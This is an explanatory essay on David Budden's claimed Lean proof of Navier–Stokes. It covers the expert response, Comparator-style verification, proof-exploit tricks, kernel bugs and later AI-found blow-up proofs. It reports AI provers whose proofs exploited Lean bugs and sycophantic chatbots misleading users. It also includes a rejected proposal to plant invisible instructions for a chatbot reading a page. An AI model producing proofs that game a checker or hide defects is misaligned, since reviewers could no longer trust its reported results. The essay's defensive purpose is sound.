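The researchers also used a different kind of AI from Budden, who had worked with ChatGPT. The paper's abstract, which a member posted in Nguyễn's thread, describes a search for unstable singularities in two related problems, flow through a porous material and a fluid without viscosity next to a wall. The researchers trained small neural networks, with thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, to approximate each solution to very high precision. According to an August 2026 article in Scientific American, the system has little in common with large language models. Budden's closest link to the work is through its software, since the researchers used a library built on JAX, and he had helped explain DeepMind's adoption of JAX in 2020.

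DeepMind was looking for blow-up. If Budden was claiming that flows stay smooth, its research pointed to the opposite conclusion, and it would have been odd to treat DeepMind's reputation as support for his result.

The people who suspected that Budden wanted publicity for his start-up offered no evidence about his intentions. Their suspicion is also a poor argument against the mathematics, because a person who wants publicity could still have a correct proof.

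### What the betting market suggests

The market on Budden's claim, *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*, gives the only numerical odds from the time. A copy from 24 December 2025 shows these prices:

| Outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| No proof, or it doesn't compile | 35% |
| Incomplete proof (`sorry`, axioms, missing lemmas) | 31% |
| Wrong problem or faulty formal statement | 24% |
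| Mathematical error or other problem | 6% |
| Lean bug | 3% |
| Validated as correct | 2% |

Bettors put 90% on the first three rows, which cover the failures where no complete proof of the right statement ever appears. They put only 6% on a mathematical error, which is how serious attempts usually fail. They rated a bug in Lean slightly more likely than a correct proof. The prices add up to 101% because of rounding.

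The exact figures are not very reliable. The page appears to show 18 traders, who were betting play money. A small group can easily move the price in such a market, and traders have little reason to correct a price that is slightly too high. Someone betting against a 2% chance would have had to tie up 98 units of play money for more than a month to gain 2. The 2% is therefore better read as "very unlikely" than as a precise estimate.

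Eight days earlier, the same site's market on Gómez-Serrano and DeepMind stood at 22%. That question had a longer deadline and similarly few traders, but the figure suggests that these bettors doubted Budden's claim without thinking the problem was out of reach for AI.

The market on Budden was due to close on 1 February 2026, and its final resolution is unknown. If Budden released nothing more in January, "No proof" best fits the published rules. That outcome applied if he had not published a complete Lean proof that compiled by the end of the month, and partial snippets did not count.

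### When outsiders are right

Dismissing people because they are outsiders is sometimes a mistake. Rute wrote that in his short time as a mathematician he had twice seen complete outsiders prove theorems close to his field. Both proofs were unreadable, but mathematicians welcomed them, eventually worked through them, and confirmed they were correct.

Rute also explained that both theorems were fairly obscure, which made it easier to take the proofs seriously. Few people had tried to prove theorems like these, so an outsider might simply have been the first to look in the right place. Navier–Stokes specialists, by contrast, had worked on the problem for about 90 years and had ruled out whole classes of arguments. An outsider could still have found something new, but would have needed to show it. Rute's two outsiders had given the referees complete proofs, however badly written.

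In the discussion of Smith's paper, one commenter made a similar point about Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, another Millennium problem. Perelman posted his papers online without waiting for experts to approve them, but he was an established geometer. Yang replied that Perelman had spent about seven years on the problem, probably much of it checking, and had asked other experts about critical points.

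It would also have been a mistake to dismiss Budden because he used AI. After the Riemann episode in April 2025, Leni Aniva wrote that language models were "far from being able to assist with mathematics". But Rute, whose doubts about Budden were based on the files, had a higher opinion of AI. In December, a few days after Budden's claim, he thought it was no longer in question whether AI could prove new theorems, only whether it could prove especially interesting ones and put them into Lean.

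OpenAI solved the problem nine months later using 10,000 AI agents running on a model unavailable to the public, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The belief that AI could not do such mathematics was therefore a bad reason to reject Budden's claim, but the objections based on his files did not depend on what AI could do.

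## Should experts have answered the claim at all?

It made sense for experts to answer the files Budden posted, because they could do so in minutes or hours and anyone could repeat their tests. They gained little by discussing his promises, since nobody can check a proof that doesn't exist yet. Eric Vergo, a participant in Freeman's thread, guessed that most of the forum had reacted the same way: "show me the files or there is nothing to talk about". They still disagreed about journalists, bets and how much help Budden should get.

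### Ignore him, help him or bet against him

On 2 January 2026 the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that he refused to engage with such claims on Twitter and ignored requests from journalists. He hoped the affair would go away on its own, but asked the others whether this was a mistake. Vergo answered that it probably would, but that problems people hope will disappear sometimes don't, and then "tend to hit pretty hard".

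A journalist had contacted Buzzard that day, to his dismay. The next morning, Buzzard wrote that the forum had no story to discuss because there was "no lean code". Budden had already posted Lean code, some of which compiled, so Buzzard presumably meant code that proved the theorem.

Elliot Glazer did the opposite and coached Budden until one of his files compiled. This made the dispute easier to settle, though it didn't produce a proof. When a file doesn't compile, people can argue for days about whether the fault lies in the mathematics or in the version of Mathlib. Once Budden's file compiled, he and his critics could agree that it contained only basic results.

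Artie Khovanov suggested that influential members of the community brief journalists bluntly and off the record about such situations. The press would then hear the experts' view without anyone having to break academic norms, which Khovanov considered ill-suited to today's media. But readers can't check an anonymous expert's opinion. Answering in public was better in this case, because anyone who doubts the statement "this file does not compile" can run the file.

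Timothy Chow proposed offering Budden a $1 million bet that he was wrong. Lean would be the arbiter, and an independent third party, perhaps the Clay Mathematics Institute, would settle the bet. Chow thought this would give the community practice in using Lean to judge famous problems, and the next day he added that the money could pay for the work on standards. He believed he could find someone to put up the stake against Budden, but as he read more, he became less confident that Budden had $1 million to spare.

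Chow himself called the idea ethically questionable, and flaws in the formal statements made it more so. If the two sides had agreed on the LeanDojo version, which Budden said he was using, he would have lost even with a correct proof, because that version was false. A fair bet needed a trustworthy formal statement and a well-tested checker, and the community was still working on both in January 2026.

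### The price of silence

A file with errors takes a few minutes to reject, and Skrivan and Olšák refuted the LeanDojo statement in less than three hours. Glazer's coaching must have taken longer, though nobody reports how long.

The start of the thread shows one small drawback of silence. Freeman, a newcomer, had searched the forum for "Budden" and "Navier" and found nothing. Google's chatbot Gemini had repeatedly given answers saying that the discussion was there, which Freeman called its "most persistent and wrong statement". Experts had by then pointed out the flaws on X, but two weeks after the claim, someone looking for their opinion on the main Lean forum could not find it.

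There is little sign that anything worse happened. Few people seem to have believed the claim, and bettors on Manifold gave it a 2% chance. Skrivan worried that a proof exploiting the faulty LeanDojo statement would damage Lean's reputation. Buzzard doubted it, writing that plenty of Lean projects already claimed "all sorts of nonsense" and that the community had never endorsed LeanDojo's project.

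The best argument for engaging is the work that came out of the thread. Skrivan looked at the LeanDojo statement because he was curious about Budden, and a day later he submitted a new version to Formal Conjectures. OpenAI's proof used the collection's statement in September. None of this required anyone to debate Budden. When Skrivan suggested posting the refutation on the Manifold page, Olšák preferred to report the fault to LeanDojo because he wasn't sure there was anything meaningful to add to "Budden's show". Kontorovich's rule, which covered Twitter and journalists, would have allowed all of this.

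### Rute's case for standards

Rute had already tried to turn the affair into something more general. On 28 December 2025 he opened a discussion of standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems, prompted by "a recent situation on X". He didn't name Budden and said he did not want the discussion to be about that case. Rute saw three problems:

1. Lean had no clear notion of "correctness" for situations where an author or an AI might be misleading the reader.
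2. Nobody had explained clearly what it would take to verify an important or disputed theorem in Lean.
3. "Cranks and contrarians" would not listen to reason, but other outsiders would if they had proper guidance.

He proposed that the community document what it expects from anyone who claims a Lean proof, test Comparator thoroughly before someone needs it, and decide how to write down target theorems so that people can check submissions against them.

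Hampus Nyberg replied that good documentation already existed in the checklist *Did you prove it?*. Neither Rute nor Boris Alexeev had known about it, and Alexeev had posted proofs without realising that they used `native_decide`. So the guidance hadn't reached even people who would have followed it. Alexeev also wanted the checklist to cover misformalization, which he considered the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

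Buzzard objected that the people who most needed such a guide would not read it, because they would believe their sycophantic chatbot instead. Patrick Stevens suggested adding a "copy to clipboard" button to the page, so that experts could tell claimants to paste the text into the chatbot. He expected current models to detect from the text that work remained. Snir Broshi replied that the page could then also contain invisible text instructing the chatbot to report failure. Stevens thought lying would be wrong and would feed suspicion of mathematicians.

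Budden's case gives Buzzard's objection some support, because it shows that guidance can teach someone to write code that compiles and still leave them without a proof. Glazer's expert help improved Budden's Lean code, but on 5 January Budden was still promising to finish. Whoever posted the supposed Riemann proof in April 2025 had also accepted criticism politely, and then posted a theorem that stated only `True`.

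But an answer can also help people other than the claimant. Glazer had in mind a referee who receives an ordinary paper with one technical lemma proved in Lean and doesn't know what to check. Chris Henson made a similar point in reply to Buzzard, writing that no technology will solve the social problem of cranks, but a standard, fairly easy tool for evaluating Lean proofs is valuable anyway. With a trusted target and a checker, a referee or journalist can get an answer without persuading the claimant.

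Glazer proposed a website for a single famous problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis. A visitor would paste a proof into a text box. If the proof compiled in Lean and used no unusual axioms, the site would display congratulations. Otherwise it would show the first defect. A companion site would demonstrate the kinds of error. Glazer listed as risks a bug in Lean, a mistake in the formal statement of the problem, and an attack on the site, which would have to accept any text a stranger typed. He suggested starting with a less famous problem.

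Glazer had a related idea, to put every open problem in its own file that people could paste into Lean's web editor. Rute sympathised but thought it might be too narrowly aimed at people who write a proof as one file and can't run Lean on their own computers, since a serious author should be able to share a working project. Budden's difficulties closely fit that description.

Chow wanted the others to be explicit about whom they were defending against. A state that wants the world to trust a weak cipher has almost unlimited expertise. An AI model may intend no harm and yet be good at sounding convincing and at finding subtle bugs. A person who refuses to admit a mistake is another kind of adversary, and no single defence works against all three. Chow also proposed tackling famous conjectures before the lemmas in ordinary preprints, because experts can agree on a conjecture's formal statement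 in advance. With a lemma, an average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem is the one in the paper.

As a test case, Chow suggested Gordeev and Haeusler's claimed proof that NP = PSPACE, a major open question about the difficulty of computation. Chow doubted the proof, but after corresponding with Haeusler, he thought Haeusler might accept that it was wrong if Lean kept rejecting it. A standard can settle a dispute with an author like that, and even when an author won't concede, it can show everyone else why the submission failed.

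### How Comparator checks a submission

Comparator was new in late 2025. In October, Rute (2025) asked in *FRO's new verifier* how it would work and whether it would replace older tools. The instructions at the time, leanprover's *Comparator* (2025), warned that nobody had independently tested its resistance to malicious input. In December, Rute still described it as "at best, in beta".

The reviewer's challenge file states the theorem, and the claimant answers with a solution file that proves it. Here is an invented challenge about a quantity that never increases:

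```lean
-- Challenge.lean, written by the reviewer
def Bounded (v : Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ M, ∀ t, v t ≤ M

theorem target (v : Nat → Nat)
    (h : ∀ t, v (t + 1) ≤ v t) : Bounded v := by
  sorry
```

`Bounded` means that one limit M holds at all times. A claimant might send back this:

```lean
-- Solution.lean, written by the claimant
def Bounded (v : Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, ∃ M, v t ≤ M

theorem target (v : Nat → Nat)
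    (h : ∀ t, v (t + 1) ≤ v t) : Bounded v :=
  fun t => ⟨v t, Nat.le_refl _⟩
```

The solution compiles without `sorry` or any axiom, and its theorem looks identical to the reviewer's. But the claimant has swapped the quantifiers in the definition, so each moment may now have its own bound. Every sequence of numbers satisfies this definition, including one that grows without limit, and the proof doesn't use the hypothesis `h`.

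According to its documentation, *Comparator*, the tool handles a submission in these steps:

1. **Build the challenge.** Comparator compiles the reviewer's file in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer.
2. **Export it.** A second program writes the compiled definitions and theorems out as plain data.
3. **Build and export the solution** in the same way. A file with errors fails here, as Budden's first file would have. The sandbox matters because Lean can run arbitrary code while it compiles a file, and a hostile solution could otherwise rewrite the challenge.
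4. **Compare the statements.** The theorem must match, and so must every definition it depends on. The invented solution fails here because of `Bounded`.
5. **Check the axioms.** Comparator rejects any proof that depends on an axiom the reviewer has not permitted. This catches `sorry`, home-made axioms and `native_decide`.
6. **Replay the proof.** Lean's kernel checks the exported definitions and proofs again, away from any code in the claimant's file.

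The last two steps guard against tricks that people had already found. Niels Voss collected many of them in Rute's discussion. In September 2023 Jannis Limperg used metaprogramming, code that manipulates Lean's own workings, to produce a proof of a contradiction that `#print axioms` did not flag. Replaying the proof through the kernel catches this, because the kernel checks the proof from scratch. In April 2025 a reader found that some published proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid, which an axiom check would have revealed. The proofs relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that sometimes made a failed search command insert `sorry` without a warning.

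The faults in Budden's files would have fallen at different steps:

| Fault | Comparator's response |
|---|---|
| Errors in the file | fails to build |
| A "solution" made of functions on a line | statement does not match |
| A speed limit added as a hypothesis or hidden in the definition of a flow | statement does not match |
| A speed limit assumed as an axiom | forbidden axiom |
| `sorry` or a working `native_decide` | forbidden axiom |
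| Wrong norm in a lemma | no objection, if the final proof is valid |
| Wrong norm in the challenge itself | not detected |

This assumes a correct challenge file, which nobody had for Navier–Stokes when Budden made his claim.

*SafeVerify*, an older tool, makes much the same comparison between two compiled files. It replays both through the kernel, then checks that each of the target's theorems and definitions appears in the submission and uses only the three standard axioms. It also reports problems with messages such as "theorem type mismatch" or "uses disallowed axioms", so its output is close to what Glazer wanted from a website. But the user has to compile the files and needs a separate sandbox to guard against hostile code. By default, SafeVerify doesn't replay imported files.

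Both tools need a trusted target. *LeanParanoia* looks for known exploits without one, but advises users to validate critical proofs with a tool that compares a challenge and a solution. Without a target, software can look for suspicious proofs but cannot determine whether the theorem is the right one.

### What can still go wrong

Comparator takes the challenge file as given. If the challenge had been LeanDojo's January statement, Comparator would have correctly rejected every honest proof, and its output would not have shown the author that the problem was in the statement.

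A challenge that leaves a blank for the answer needs special care. Suppose the reviewer asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true:

```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge :
    RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The reviewer wants the solver to replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False`. A solver can instead fill in `RiemannHypothesis` and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open. The same trick would work on a Navier–Stokes challenge in this form. Skrivan's four separate statements avoid the problem because they leave no definition for the solver to fill in.

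The kernel can have bugs too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar published in July 2026. The disproof, produced with help from AI, contained no `sorry` and exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another language, because it happened to exploit a different bug there. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a short example of the fault. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported another bug, present in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, that allowed a fake proof to appear with the editor's blue check marks beside it.

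These bugs are a reason to use several up-to-date kernels, but they have little to do with Budden's claim. A kernel bug matters when a file passes every other check, and his critics never reached that stage of checking. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked.

### The advice in late 2026

The official advice on when to use Comparator became stricter. An earlier edition of The Lean Language Reference said it should be necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. By November 2026 the reference recommended it for every AI-generated proof that nobody had reviewed, whatever the author intended. That would have included Budden's files.

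Comparator also came into routine use. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems accepts any correct solution that passes Comparator, and the *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* uses it to mark students' exercises.

Lean now includes a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of those four, con-leche, has been proved never to accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent and the compiler works correctly. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But some AI-written projects are many times larger than Mathlib, and de Moura admits that the current method does not scale to them.

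When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the community rushed to check it and, as Breitner recounts, used con-leche to do so. Experts were willing to set aside other work for an extraordinary claim once they had a complete file to run.

The clearest guidance for everyone else appeared that month on Buzzard's Xena blog, where *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarizes them as whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

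The post puts the statement first, and shows why with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This statement looks right and compiles, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would spot the error at once. Other statements are much harder to read. A proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib.

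Compiling a proof can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

It has also become more reasonable to ask claimants for a complete Lean proof before reading anything else. Cook notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI needed 17 hours to verify its 166-page Navier–Stokes paper in Lean, a job he estimates would take 132,800 hours of human work by older methods. A commenter put the computing cost at one or two million dollars, so few individuals could afford to verify a proof of that length. For more ordinary papers, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026)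 gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI can change the meaning of an argument while translating it, so that Lean accepts a valid proof of the theorem even though the written proof is wrong. This is part of the harder problem that Chow had set aside, and Comparator doesn't address it because it doesn't examine the paper.

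In January, Rute said that he worried more about "the little theorems", which few people would examine, than about Millennium problems. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 supported his concern. About 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in around 38 of those, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. By mid-November, nobody had yet worked through all four questions for many of the papers.

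## Did the later solution of the problem change the verdict?

The later solution did not change the verdict on Budden's files. In 2026 other people proved that a smooth flow can blow up, but their proofs do not repair his files. If he was trying to prove statement A, global regularity in whole space, that statement now appears to be false, so he could never have finished his proof.

### A vortex with a smooth force

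On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published its proof of C and D. It shows that for every viscosity, a smooth force can set a fluid initially at rest moving so that its maximum speed becomes infinite at time t = 1. The force acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time, and the fluid's kinetic energy stays bounded.

With a force, it is easy to write down a flow that blows up. Take any incompressible velocity u and any pressure p, and define

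f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p.

The flow then solves the equations, because f makes up any difference between the two sides. But if u blows up, f usually does too, and Fefferman requires a smooth force. The hard part is to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the terms on the right cancel precisely enough to keep f smooth.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex around a vertical axis. Near the middle, fluid spirals inward and flows out up and down along the axis. The fluid spins faster as it moves in, like a skater who pulls in their arms. Friction carries some of the spin back out, but the inflow keeps bringing in more.

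Write τ = 1 − t for the time left before the blow-up, and let h be a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Up to constant factors, the core of the vortex has radius τ^(1/2), height τ^(1/2 − h) and top speed τ^(−1/2 − h). Multiplying the square of the speed by the volume gives a kinetic energy of about τ^(1/2 − 3h). With h = 0.005 and all the constants set to 1, the numbers are:

| Time left | Radius | Height | Top speed | Kinetic energy |
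|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.1 | 0.102 | 10.2 | 0.107 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0105 | 105 | 0.0115 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.00107 | 1,070 | 0.00123 |

This is very close to the chain of smaller, faster copies that the scaling argument allows, in which the speed grows like one over the width. The small extra power h makes the spin slightly faster than that, so friction slowly weakens relative to the spin. OpenAI compares the lengthening vortex to spaghetti, but because h is less than 1/100, the ratio of its height to its radius grows tenfold only after the remaining time has shrunk by a factor of more than 10^100.

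The core nearly satisfies the equations on its own, but it has to join the slower fluid outside. In the ring between them, the terms of the equations do not cancel, and the force needed to balance them would become infinite at t = 1. OpenAI's solution fills the ring with short-lived waves, which the paper calls pulses. A tiny external force starts each pulse. Neighbouring layers of the surrounding flow move at different speeds, and the pulse grows by taking energy from this flow until friction damps it.

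A pulse's velocity averages to zero around the ring, but the pulse can still carry net momentum. Some fluid moves outward while spinning faster than its surroundings, and some moves inward while spinning more slowly, so both motions carry spin outward. The construction combines two families of pulses, which carry rotational and vertical momentum in different proportions, to cancel the infinite part of the missing force. Further corrections remove the remaining infinite terms. With a millionth of a unit of time left, the fluid's velocity is changing at a rate of about a billion in the table's units, but the outside force remains bounded.

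OpenAI's researchers also set up their search differently from what is known of Budden's. They asked separate groups of AI agents to prove A or B and to prove C or D, so that a model's tendency to agree with its user would not push every group towards the same answer. Nearly 100 agents first found a blow-up for the Euler equation without a force in about 50 hours. The researchers gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started.

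### The debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Scientific American credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with originally developing the approach the AI used, which reaches a blow-up through the force. It quotes Córdoba as saying, "We're a little bit in shock."

One of their earlier theorems concerned flow through a porous material in the plane. As Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu summarize it, the fluid starts with a smooth density, and the gradients of its density and velocity become infinite at t = 1. The force was smooth in space but only had to stay bounded in time. Statement C requires a force that is smooth in both, and making it smooth in time was a large part of the remaining work.

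On 8 September, Tao (2026) explained their method on Mastodon. They start with a flow and repeatedly add small, localized ripples of ever shorter wavelength. The existing flow amplifies each ripple exponentially, so that the ripple dominates by the time the next one is added. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had just used this approach to get blow-up with a smooth force for several equations, including the three-dimensional Euler equations.

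OpenAI's pulses also draw their energy from a larger flow and appear on finer and finer scales. But in the older method, according to Tao, the ripples hardly affect the larger flow, while OpenAI's construction depends on that effect to cancel the missing force. So OpenAI's proof takes its general route from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and uses a similar kind of amplification, but it adds a substantial mechanism of its own. The first version of OpenAI's paper did not cite them, as Riehl (2026) pointed out. OpenAI replaced it the same day with a version one page longer.

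Credit is also disputed because OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour about Alpöge and Buckmaster's work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before its release.

### Blow-up without a force

On 20 November Tao reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, had proved blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations without a force. Buckmaster shares the work in a public repository, *navier-stokes*.

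Their proof starts from a flow that is approximately "discretely self-similar", which means that it repeats itself on a smaller scale after a fixed step. If s is the time left before the blow-up, an exactly self-similar flow of this kind satisfies

u(x, s) = λ u(λx, λ²s)

for one particular number λ greater than 1. This is the chain of copies from the scaling argument again, but now the fluid has to produce each copy from the previous one, with no outside help.

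Alpöge and Buckmaster found the approximate flow numerically, then proved that an exact one lies close to it. The square root of 2 gives a simple example of this approach. A calculator shows that 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is more than 2. Since squaring is continuous, some number between 1.414 and 1.415 has a square of exactly 2. For a fluid, the unknown is a whole velocity field, so the proof needs much more elaborate estimates, but the conclusion has the same form. If the approximate flow comes close enough to satisfying the equations, and small changes to it have controllable effects, an exact solution exists nearby.

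Such a proof depends on its numerical calculation. Ordinary rounding errors could invalidate it, so every number needs a guaranteed margin of error. The list of axioms would show whether the Lean version relies on `native_decide` for those margins. Tao does not discuss this in his note. He describes the strategy as broadly clear and the paper as "technically human-readable", but says the paper needs more work to become a properly written proof.

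### What the two results mean for a claim of regularity

The September result left statement A open, because A allows no external force and the vortex in OpenAI's proof needs one. Someone could therefore accept the whole proof and still believe A without contradiction.

Blow-up without a force is different. Suppose a flow u starts from a velocity u₀ that meets Fefferman's conditions and blows up at time T. If A were true, there would also be a smooth solution v with the same starting velocity that lasts forever. Let w = v − u be the difference between the two. Subtract one equation from the other, multiply by w, and integrate over space. At any time before T this gives

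½ d/dt ∫ |w|² dx = −ν ∫ |∇w|² dx − ∫ (w · ∇)u · w dx ≤ M ∫ |w|² dx,

where M is a bound on the derivatives of u up to that time. The pressure has dropped out because both flows are incompressible. The integral of |w|² starts at zero, and it can grow no faster than 2M times its own size, so it stays at zero. The two flows are therefore identical until T. But u becomes infinite there and v does not, which is a contradiction. *Instantaneous Type I blow-up and non-uniqueness of smooth solutions* gives the same conclusion: by uniqueness, a finite-time blow-up in three dimensions would contradict global existence.

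Tao's note doesn't list the conditions on the initial velocity in Alpöge and Buckmaster's theorem. Blow-up for the unforced equations normally means blow-up from smooth data with finite energy, and the prize problem requires data that also decay quickly. If Alpöge and Buckmaster's flow starts from such data, A is false.

The consequences for Budden depend on which statement he had in mind, and no source records that.

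| If Budden meant to prove | After September 2026 | After November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A, regularity in whole space | undecided | false, if the initial velocity meets Fefferman's conditions |
| B, regularity in a periodic box | undecided | false only if the blow-up also occurs in a box |
| C or D, breakdown | true | true |

The first row is the most likely if Freeman accurately described the claim as being that the equation is "well behaved". In that case, Budden could not have completed a proof even with the best Lean programmers. Either his argument would have contained an error or his formal statement would have expressed a different claim. Nobody could have raised this objection in January because nobody knew it yet.

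The later solution didn't change the verdict. If Budden meant to prove breakdown, his conclusion was correct, but his critics were still right about his proof, because a proof that other people found later doesn't make his valid.

### The same three questions for the new proofs

A reader can put OpenAI's release through the same three questions that Budden's files failed.

OpenAI published a complete repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, which names the version of Lean it needs, 4.34.0-rc2. Once Lean's installer is in place, a reader can build everything with two commands:

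```
lake exe cache get
lake build
```

The first downloads a compiled copy of Mathlib, and the second compiles the proofs. This spares readers the confusion over versions that made Budden's single files so hard to judge.

The most persuasive evidence on assumptions comes from critics of the release. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code gives no guarantee for the written paper, but they accept that it shows the theorem is correct. The repository also includes challenge files and instructions for *Comparator*, so a sceptic can check the axioms and the statement without taking OpenAI's word. On the main page, readers are invited to run this check, but no result is reported. This is weaker evidence than a published run by an independent group, but much stronger than what Budden offered, because anyone can run the check.

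OpenAI's proof differs most from Budden's in its formal statement. OpenAI took the statement from Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures instead of writing its own, and proved both breakdown theorems there, `navier_stokes_breakdown_R3` for C and `navier_stokes_breakdown_periodic` for D. Budden's candidates were the faulty definition in `ns-lite.lean` and LeanDojo's false statement.

The statement of OpenAI's theorem is also unusually hard to get wrong by accident. The fluid starts at rest, and a velocity of zero is smooth, decays and has no divergence, so the gap in Skrivan's draft, which allowed an initial velocity that no incompressible fluid can have, couldn't have produced this result. The force is zero outside a bounded region and a limited time, so it meets every decay condition. A reader checking the statement can concentrate on whether the force is smooth and whether the definition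 of a solution is right.

The paper has to be judged separately, because OpenAI's Lean proof does not follow it exactly. Bastounis and colleagues found one discrepancy in the uniqueness argument. OpenAI needs this argument because a flow that blows up proves C only if no other solution with the same force avoids the blow-up. In unbounded space, another solution v might be badly behaved far away. The paper deals with this by multiplying everything by a function that fades to zero at a distance of about R, and then letting R grow. This leaves an extra term from the pressure, which the paper and the Lean code bound by different methods, with different results.

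Another, simpler discrepancy is in a lemma where the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean code uses m + 5. The Lean estimate is weaker but still enough to prove the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Readers can rely on the Lean code if they only want to know whether C is true, but to learn from the paper they still need to check it as they would any other.

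Less is known about the November release. Tao confirms that the unforced Navier–Stokes proof comes with a Lean formalization and links to the repository, but does not describe the formalization's axioms or its formal statement. A sceptic could check both by running the files.

### The January judgement in hindsight

Some of the arguments against Budden were reasonable at the time but would be weak against a similar claim today. Deane Yang had thought a year too short to find and check a solution, but OpenAI's agents found one in less than four days. Rute counted it against Budden that he talked of writing all his Lean code at the last minute. That inference was still fair in January, but by September OpenAI's model GPT‑6 Astra could write all the Lean code from a finished proof in 17 hours.

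If A is false, every attempt to prove it had to fail, however good the author, so the failed proofs were poor evidence of how hard it would be to prove the opposite.

Forecasts of a solution turned out to be too cautious. The Manifold market on a solution by Gómez-Serrano and DeepMind fell from 22% in December 2025 to 13% by March 2026. That price wasn't necessarily wrong, because the market covered only that collaboration, so a proof by OpenAI doesn't count. A broader forecast in June 2026 gave a 27% chance that anyone would solve the problem by 2030. OpenAI announced its proof less than three months later.

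A single surprise doesn't prove that 27% was wrong, because events with that probability happen about one time in four. The timing is more telling. If the forecasters had spread their 27% evenly over the period, the chance of a solution in the first three months would have been

1 − 0.73^(3/42) ≈ 0.02,

or about 2%. By coincidence, this is the same as the price the December market put on Budden's proof. Demis Hassabis did much better with his prediction of January 2025. He was about two months too early, and had presumably hoped that his own company would do it.

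The two 2% figures measure different things. Bettors on Budden's claim could look at what he had posted. Suppose one of them had known in December 2025 that AI would solve the problem within a year. That would have been a good reason to take any AI-assisted claim more seriously. The crude estimate from past failures gave a new claim a 1 in 77 chance, and the bettor might have raised it tenfold, to about 13%. Suppose the bettor then opened the first file and found that it didn't compile. If people with a complete proof released such a file only one-fiftieth as often as people without one, the chance would drop to about 0.3%. The factor of fifty is a guess, but even a factor of ten would leave the chance below 2%.

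A forecast about the problem as a whole has to cover every attempt, including those known only to the people making them. In June 2026 the forecasters had no files to read. The model that found the proof was not yet usable either, since OpenAI says its training began on 28 August, eleven days before the announcement.
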